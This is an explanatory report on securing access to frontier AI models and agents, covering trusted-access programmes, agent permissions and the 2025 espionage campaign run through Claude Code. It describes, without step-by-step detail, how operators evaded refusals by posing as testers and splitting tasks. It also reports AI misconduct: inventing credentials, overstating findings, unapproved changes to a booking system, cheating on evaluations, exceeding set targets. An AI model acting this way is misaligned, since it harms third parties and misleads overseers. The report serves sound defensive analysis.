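# Security of access to frontier AI models and agents, and how regulators treat it

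## What access to an AI model means and how it is secured

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models and sell access to them over the internet for writing, programming and analysis. The strongest can also find flaws in other people's software and write code that exploits those flaws, so governments have begun to ask who may use the models and how companies secure that use. Access control means the rules and mechanisms that determine who or what may use a system, and for which actions.

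The question of access matters most for critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, hospitals and payments. An operator can use a capable model to find and repair weak points in its own software, but an intruder can use the same model to find those weak points and break in. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, notes more generally that a system that writes working code can also help write malicious code. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, attackers already build models into their own tools to automate reconnaissance and develop attack software. Because defenders and attackers use the same ability, access rules can only limit who uses a model and for what.

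A hypothetical water utility supplies a mid-sized town and pays an AI company for an AI agent, which is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps on computer systems with little human direction. The agent keeps the maintenance records by reading technicians' notes and updating the history of each pump and valve. It also drafts orders for spare parts. The model runs on the AI company's servers. The computers that open valves and dose chlorine are on a separate network, which the agent has no legitimate reason to access.

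### Four kinds of access

"Access" to a model can mean having a copy of the model, using it on someone else's servers, using a version with fewer safeguards, or an agent's access to other systems. A measure that secures one of these may do nothing to secure the others.

Training a model adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how strongly each node in the model's network affects the next. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company that trained it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and the main security risk is theft. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) class protection against theft as "containment", separately from "deployment" measures such as filters and usage monitoring. The two need separate attention because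 the developer's filters run on its own servers, so a stolen copy of the model would run without them.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and nobody can recall. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a company can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of use, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards and retire the model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. They also cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. That model is now old, and developers have looked for ways to make tampering harder. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), such techniques can't prevent tampering, because enough further training on enough data undoes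 the safeguards of any model.

There are still good reasons to want the weights. If the water utility ran an open-weight model on its own server, its pump records would stay in the building, and no supplier or foreign government could switch the model off. But no provider would be watching if an employee used it to look for a way into a neighbouring utility's network.

With hosted access, the model's weights stay with the provider. The customer sends a request through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and the provider's server returns the answer. The provider decides who gets an account and on what terms. Security can fail when, for example, a thief copies a customer's API key, a customer registers under a false name, or a legitimate customer violates the terms. The provider can stop all of these by closing the account, but only if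 it notices them. Closing the account does not recover what the user has already received, so a thief who obtained working attack code would still have it.

A provider can also run a version of the model with fewer safeguards. Some developers have test versions, which they call "helpful-only", that were never trained to decline harmful requests. In other cases, the provider switches off the filters around an unchanged model. A contractor testing the utility's defences, for example, may legitimately need the model to write a working exploit, which the public version would decline to do. A provider can serve such users through a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted users a stronger or less restricted model than the public gets. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have released models on restricted terms. The provider can still revoke access, but only if it knows whose access to revoke, and its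 security now depends on every organisation it has let in. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group of outsiders had reached Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, partly through one member's work as a contractor, and that they still had access when Bloomberg published.

Outside evaluators, who test a model for dangerous abilities before its release, also want the less guarded version, because filters can hide what the model can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for them.

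- AL1 ("black-box") lets evaluators send requests and read the results, including from the helpful-only version and with the filters off.
- AL2 ("grey-box") lets them also train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities behind each piece of output.
- AL3 ("white-box") opens the model's internal computations to them.

Each higher level also gives evaluators more information about the model. AL1 already assumes that they have at least 20 business days, whereas outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. The levels rank how deeply an evaluator can look into a model, but they are a poor guide to danger. AL1 reveals the least about the model's internals but includes the version an attacker would most want. The higher levels add the risk that an evaluator reconstructs trade secrets or, in the extreme case, the weights. Charnock and colleagues think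 companies can contain these risks with accounts that expire automatically, audit trails, and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers. They consider AL2 feasible today. They found no precedent for AL3 on a closed model, so their confidence in that level rests on practice in other industries.

An agent's access to other systems runs in the opposite direction, from the model to the utility's record database, email and ordering system, using whatever credentials (keys, passwords, tokens) someone has given it. The provider decides which tools the agent can operate, but the utility, as the customer, decides what to connect them to and so controls most of this access. Security fails when the agent, or someone steering it, does something nobody authorised. The utility can withdraw the credentials in a minute, but it may not be able to undo what the agent did with them. In August,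 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report of an Australian case in which an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had asked for a booking but had not explicitly approved any of this, and the agent could not reverse it.

### Identity, permission and least privilege

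Access control on computers relies on four functions that are much older than AI. Authentication establishes who is asking, with a password, a key or a certificate. Authorisation determines what that person or program may do. Logging records what they did, and revocation removes the permission. In the utility's case, all of this has to happen twice. The AI company authenticates the technician who opens the app, and the record database authenticates the agent that then changes an entry. If three technicians and the agent log in to the database with the same password and nothing else identifies them, the log would not show whether a person or the agent made an edit, and nobody could revoke the agent's access without locking out the staff.

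The fullest official advice on this is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), the US agency that oversees infrastructure security, announced it on 1 May. The agencies recommend that every agent have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and that systems reject any agent or key missing from a register of approved agents. Credentials should expire when the job ends. Systems should check permission at each request, because an agent approved at start-up may still be relying on that approval hours later, after circumstances have changed. Agents should not be able to write to the logs that record their actions.

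Much of the rest of the guidance applies least privilege, the principle that a user or agent gets only the permissions its task needs. One of the agencies' scenarios, about a purchasing agent, could easily apply to the utility. To save trouble, the utility gives its agent broad rights over finance, email and contracts, and never reviews them. An attacker breaks into a minor scheduling tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's rights, changes a supplier's contract and approves a payment. The logs look normal and no alarm sounds because the actions came from a trusted identity. Security engineers call it a "confused deputy" when someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them. If the agent had only been able to draft orders, the attacker could have created false drafts but not changed the contract or approved the payment.

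In the agencies' other example, which involves no break-in, an insider asks a software-updating agent to install a patch on all machines and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the group with authority over those logs. This happens because the system checks the agent's permissions but not the insider's.

The principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs is settled, but the method for applying it to AI agents is still in draft. A payroll program does the same thing every month, so its owner can list the files it needs. Agents are harder to restrict because they are valued for handling loosely described tasks. The utility, for example, cannot list in advance every document its agent will need to work out why a pump keeps failing. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the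 US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how to set permissions for such agents, and how an agent should prove that it acts on a particular person's behalf. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of the replies and now takes comments on a rolling basis, according to its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

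Meanwhile, the agencies recommend a workaround. The agent starts with few rights, receives extra ones for a single high-impact action, and loses them afterwards, and a human approves any step where a mistake would be serious. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which steps need approval. This helps, but it slows the work and depends on the approver paying attention. A supervisor at the utility who has approved two hundred correct orders may not read the next one. People who supervise automated systems tend to trust them too much, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the limits of human oversight.

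### Safety classifiers and jailbreaks

Permissions control who may use a model and which systems an agent may touch, but not what a permitted user asks for. For that, providers train models to decline harmful requests and add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers judged harmful. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. Developers collect known jailbreaks and train new models to resist them, while attackers look for new ones. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one public exercise gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. In tests described in a November 2025 update to the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Success rates for some attacks had been falling, and the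 figure predates the models of 2026. But even at a much lower rate, a determined attacker would still have a workable method, because most accounts allow far more than ten attempts. Developers therefore combine several safeguards, so that if one fails, another may still block the attack.

Classifiers are also limited because the text they judge often does not show the user's purpose. An engineer at a utility and an attacker might both ask whether the software on a certain pump controller has a known flaw, and how someone would exploit it. The classifier has to block the question for both or allow it for both, so it cannot stop the attacker without also hindering the defender. Better filtering cannot fully resolve this, because the message does not establish who is asking or whether they are authorized. This is the argument for identity verification, which means checking who a customer is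 before granting access. Banks call this "know your customer".

Outsiders have little evidence of how firmly companies commit to such measures. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A young industry was bound to score poorly against these criteria, but a company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the strictness of the criteria is unlikely to be the only reason for the low scores. The study measured written promises, so a company may protect its models better than its policy suggests.

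### Why autonomy changes the problem

A chatbot produces text that a person has to read and act on. If it gives a utility technician a wrong instruction for a valve, the technician may notice the error before turning the valve. An agent acts directly, with whatever permissions it holds, so a mistake, a jailbreak or a malicious instruction can change a record or send an order before anyone reviews it.

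It also gives outsiders a way in without an account. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software. At the utility, a doctored manual from a parts supplier could work the same way. The attack would work even if the AI company had verified every customer, because the attacker is not a customer.

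Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent told to keep a server running without interruption might disable security updates, because updates force restarts. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In the same document, they observe that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work, so some organisations already use agents for work the advice excludes.

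Toh and Jain propose a scale of autonomy with five levels. At level 0, a system only answers prompts. At level 1, it uses tools while a person confirms. At level 2, it carries out longer plans with human checkpoints, and at level 3 it works for extended periods with delegated authority over outside systems. At level 4, it can acquire resources, create further agents or change its own deployment. No regulator has to follow the scale, and its top level is rather broad, because it groups commercial agents that already create sub-agents for routine subtasks with systems that change their own deployment. The scale is still useful for seeing what changes when a customer adjusts a setting. While a supervisor must approve each order, the utility's agent is at level 2. If the utility lets it send orders overnight, it moves to level 3, even though the model, account and classifiers stay the same.

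The provider of a chatbot could concentrate on who the users are and what they ask. The provider of an agent must also control what the agent can reach, by deciding which tools to offer, what permissions they carry by default, and where the agent has to stop and ask. It cannot do this alone, because it has no map of the utility's network and may not know that a forgotten maintenance laptop connects the record system to the computers that dose the chlorine. The utility should know its own network, but it sees little of how the model behind the agent works or when an update has changed the agent's behaviour.

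## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude accounts

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its programming agent. It concluded that a group was using the agent to break into other organisations' networks and copy their data, and described the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group used the model on Anthropic's servers, through accounts that Anthropic could close, but Anthropic did not recognise the campaign until the intrusions were under way.

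Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and assessed "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about thirty organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions and named no victims. Some coverage, including CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, mistakenly gave the number of targets as the number of organisations breached. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

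### How the group and the model divided the work

The group had built a framework that passed tasks to several instances of Claude at once. After an operator entered a target, Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote and tested code to exploit them, collected passwords, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It did much of this with ordinary open-source security-testing tools. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points per target, for example to approve the move from surveying to breaking in or to decide which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

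Anthropic estimated from the timing and volume of requests that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At the peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its web summary and corrected this a day later.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks. The operators evaded this by pretending to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. A filter that reads one request at a time is very unlikely to detect an attack disguised in these ways.

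The group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It has not disclosed how many accounts the group used, who opened them or under what names. The bans came too late for some victims, as Anthropic found signs that the group had already handed access to their networks to other teams.

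Claude overstated its findings, reported credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What outside researchers doubted

*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) reports that many people in the security industry were underwhelmed and thought the AI's actual role unclear. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the affair "a marketing stunt". Anthropic sells AI for defence and recommends it in its report on the campaign. But the report also describes the company's own product spying on governments and making up passwords, which would be odd in an advertisement.

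Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their networks, and that the techniques it described were standard ones that defenders can already detect. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. A water utility without such an agreement still could not search its own logs for signs of the group, and independent researchers could not check Anthropic's claims.

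Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks the AI had accelerated, how often people had to intervene, or how reliable the output was. Klein acknowledged to CyberScoop that people built the framework, which he called the hardest part, and that a person had to review Claude's findings before it moved from survey to attack. The 80 to 90% figure therefore covers the execution of the attacks but not the engineering that made them possible. Klein also estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten people without the AI. This estimate is more useful than the percentage because it describes the labor the group saved, but both come from the only company that has the logs.

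The attribution to China also rests largely on evidence that Anthropic has not published. Klein mentioned overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups, and targets that would have interested the Ministry of State Security. The operators worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that a state group with access to private models would use a closely watched American one, and suggested that it wanted to be seen. Claude may also have been better at the job, but the public evidence does not show why the operators chose it.

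### What newer models do in a simulated network

Skeptics in 2025 could point to how much the human operators still had to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has since measured how far a model gets without them. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to copy sensitive data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps across nine milestones, which include stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering software. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

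Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With ten attempts per model, the difference between three and six could easily be chance, though the difference between none and six is unlikely to be.

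AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", matters more to the water utility. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer that operates physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. The newer version completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

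These runs needed no operator to approve each stage. The original evaluation of "The Last Ones" also used a standard agent with common security tools, rather than a custom framework like the one Klein called the hardest part of the 2025 campaign. Some of the human work that the critics stressed is therefore no longer necessary, at least against an undefended network.

Performance also depends on how much computing an attacker buys. Evaluators measure this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress* found that, across seven models, each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same amount of progress, with no plateau within the range tested. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI calculated that a full attempt of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so an attacker whose first attempt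 fails can easily pay for more.

AISI estimates the speed of progress from a separate set of shorter tasks. It determines how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. These rates multiply the length by about 2.8 and 5.9 per year, respectively. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

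The doubling times are less reliable than they look. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure how much models improve. Most of the human times are experts' estimates, not measurements. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep old and new models comparable, which understates what the new ones can do. It later found that raising such caps changes how fast the most capable models appear to improve. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating behaviour in all its cyber capability evaluations, which is a reason for some caution about any single success rate.

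The newest results come from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classes it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI says such a model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. The first success took 29 hours and was against a copy of the browser that turned out to lack some of the released product's protections.

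*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports that the average success rate on its attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. On real software and hardware with no planted flaws, Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

### What a simulated range cannot show

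AISI's ranges leave out most of what makes a real intrusion difficult. The attacker is already inside, nobody is watching the network, there are no defensive tools, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* likewise calls for tests with active defenders. The British Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI leaves the lab* also warns that synthetic tests give a limited understanding of real-world use.

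The "Cooling Tower" result shows that a model can carry an attack through to simulated industrial equipment. It does not show whether a model could cross from the water utility's office network to the separate network that controls chlorine dosing, or what would happen if an engineer noticed the change and took over by hand. The test had no defenders, but that offers little comfort, since a small utility may have nobody watching its network at night.

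There is less evidence from real systems. GTG-1002 used a 2025 model and human help to break into several organisations, but failed at most of its targets. In July 2026, AISI described a two-week exercise in which its staff used frontier models to attack a test copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed a previously unknown misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

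### Whether identity checks would have stopped the group

Regulators who want providers to know their customers reason roughly that control of accounts is a security measure, because misuse of a hosted model passes through an account and whoever controls the accounts can limit it. AISI states the technical premise that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all depend on control over access to the model. The 2025 campaign supports this reasoning, since Anthropic could shut the group out of Claude.

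The campaign is much weaker evidence for checking identities when an account is opened. If Anthropic had required a passport and a company registration from every Claude Code user, an intelligence service could have issued genuine passports in false names, set up a front company, or taken over the account of a customer who had passed the check years earlier. The requirement would probably have caused this group some expense and delay. Anthropic instead improved its classifiers and began work on early detection of autonomous attacks, both of which focus on what an account does, regardless of who holds it.

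Verifying users' identities could still have helped with detection. Members of the group claimed to work for security firms, and Claude could not check this. A provider that knows a user's employer can check whether the firm exists and does this kind of work. It can also ask for proof that the target's owner agreed to the test, which a legitimate tester should already have. Forging the consent of thirty organisations, some of them government agencies, is much harder than forging one identity, because the provider can contact the organisations directly. Checking consent delays honest testers, and it works only if the provider can tell which systems the agent is accessing. Verified identities might also have shortened the ten days spent finding and closing accounts, if several accounts had led back to the same firm or payer.

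Identity checks would do more against attackers with fewer resources than GTG-1002 had, and that is the best argument for them. Anthropic warns that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale, and RAND's title makes a similar point about novices. Such people can buy stolen identities too, but they cannot invent a convincing security firm with staff and clients as easily as a state can. There are many cases to which this argument could apply. The malware catalogue Malpedia's entry for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report lists 37 identifiers of the kind Anthropic gave to GTG-1002, though the list alone does not show how serious each case was.

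A state group that loses its accounts can also switch to another model. Saade had expected the group to use its own model from the start. By July 2026, it could also have downloaded GLM-5.2 and run it on its own machines. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that got as far on "The Last Ones" as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025.

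## Restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI

GTG-1002 used a product that Anthropic sold to the general public. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to users it had chosen. A week later, OpenAI invited security professionals to verify their identity and apply for access to its own cyber model. Hand-picking users excludes most people who have a good use for the model, but an application process will admit some people who lie convincingly.

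### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners, and other banks soon asked for access.

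The partners were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected them to search code, test finished programs without seeing the source, and carry out penetration tests, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $2.5 million to two open-source security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Unlike the credits, which cover only use of the model, the donations can also pay people to write fixes.

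In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The clearest selection rule, given in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), is that a successful attack on the partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, and many suppliers of widely used software. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

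The hypothetical water utility would probably not have qualified because it serves one mid-sized town, but the company that writes the software for its pump controllers might have. Favouring suppliers makes sense because one fix reaches every customer who installs it. However, no supplier would find a mistake in the utility's own network settings.

Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. It therefore intended Glasswing to give defenders a head start, and the project's value depends on how many flaws they fix in that time.

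### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws before the launch. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to that machine. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The developers of both programs had released fixes by the time Anthropic described the flaws.

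By early June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives much larger totals for October, with at least 129,000 verified flaws in partners' systems between April and July, and 5,500 more from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 were rated high or critical.

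These counts are rough. They draw on 33 reports from partners, who sorted their findings in different ways, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. That estimate would be too high if the partners with the most to report were the most likely to answer.

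Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports far fewer repairs, with just over 9,300 patches, equal to about 7% of the number of flaws counted. The share of flaws repaired may be higher, since one patch can close several flaws and the data are incomplete. But Anthropic had said in June that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Finding a flaw protects nobody until it is repaired, and attackers would have good reason to steal a partner's list of unrepaired flaws.

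Publicly available models can do some of this work. CyberScoop reported that users patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches, while it ran on the public model Claude Opus 4.8.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with an automated identity check for individuals and a separate arrangement for a limited number of organisations. On 14 April, OpenAI added more tiers and reserved a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest. The model declines fewer security requests than ordinary GPT-5.4 and can analyse compiled programs without their source code (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*).

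Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's list of about 40 organisations with OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. But OpenAI's numbers cover its whole programme, and far fewer users may have received its strongest model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found OpenAI's announcement hard to follow. Users could pass an automated check with a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed, but they had to fill in another form to ask for the best tools, and OpenAI chose who got GPT-5.4-Cyber.

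With the next model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI described three levels:

- Default access has the standard safeguards and suits general work.
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber has safeguards adjusted for verified defenders, who might review code, analyse malware or check that a patch works.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber is the most permissive version, for specialised and authorised work, and comes with stronger verification and account controls.

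OpenAI also tightened login security with its Advanced Account Security setting, which replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys and turns off account recovery by email or text message. Organisations can instead attest that their own login system resists phishing. A physical key also makes a vetted account harder to resell because nobody can copy the key, as an article on the FIDO Alliance website points out. It would not stop an approved user from letting a colleague use their computer.

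According to SecurityBrief US, OpenAI says access should depend on who is using the system, how they are using it and what other signs of trust are available. Judging how people use the system requires OpenAI to see what they do, so it said it might limit the permissive models where it has little visibility, such as when a customer has an agreement that OpenAI stores none of the customer's data. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* reports that some third-party platforms might face the same limits.

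### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak, its wider cyber-defence programme, into two tiers. Only the higher tier gives partners the more advanced security model (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). Daybreak Blue is for defenders, and Daybreak Red is for authorised offensive work, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* names the model released with the change as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

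OpenAI now offers the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra only through Daybreak Red. On 5 November, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, only selected Red customers have it so far, and OpenAI plans to extend it to all approved Red customers within weeks. By default, API requests must come from approved networks. OpenAI monitors cyber tasks, checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, and limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure.

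OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, TechCrunch described the 948 more cautiously as "potential issues" and put the cost of the search at $1.2 million. That works out to under $1,300 per issue. There are still few independent checks of these results.

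OpenAI also trained the model to keep to the targets the user sets. Without its usual safety instructions, it went beyond those targets in 0.07% of test runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. This is a large improvement if it holds outside the test, but a vetted tester can still cause an accident on someone else's system.

### One model sold as two products

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for general sale and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Fable's classifiers pass flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. Vetted users of Mythos can use the model's cyber abilities (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic charged the same for both versions, at $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output, which is 60% cheaper than Mythos Preview.

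On 9 June, Anthropic said that its safeguards were now strong enough for a general release. On 2 June, it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built such safeguards. Its launch post describes months of improvements and extensive testing, so the work may have been nearly finished by 2 June. But outsiders could not tell from the two statements what standard the safeguards now met that they had not met a week earlier.

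The split lets far more people use the model for ordinary work, and more than 95% of early Fable sessions never triggered the fallback. Before June, an outsider needed a partner's access to reach Mythos-level cyber abilities. Now that the public can use the same underlying model, someone who could reliably get past Fable's classifiers would gain much of what an impostor could get from the Mythos programme. Even the strictest vetting for Mythos therefore cannot make up for weak classifiers on Fable.

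Anthropic admitted that it had set the classifiers cautiously and they would block some legitimate security work. It has since loosened them or made them more precise. Anthropic kept the split in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocked requests alone can't confirm this, because blocks would also fall if the classifiers missed more attacks.

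Business customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security without joining the verification programme. The main restriction is on what they can do with the model, since the product is for scanning code and tracking repairs. This could suit an organisation that wants to find flaws in its code but does not need to write exploits. It is less clear how the restriction helps protect open-source code, since an attacker could scan the same public files and exploit the flaws before anyone installs a patch.

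### Anthropic's three tiers

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then offered reduced safeguards on other Claude models. Applicants now choose among three tiers, all including Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
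| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 | None |

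An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its business registration number. For Red Team Access, it must show evidence of real security work, such as a testing accreditation, a redacted test report or staff with recognised certificates. It must also run background checks, use company-controlled devices and limit outgoing network traffic. A false identity alone would satisfy few of these conditions, so the programme is a better obstacle to a group like GTG-1002 than a passport check would have been.

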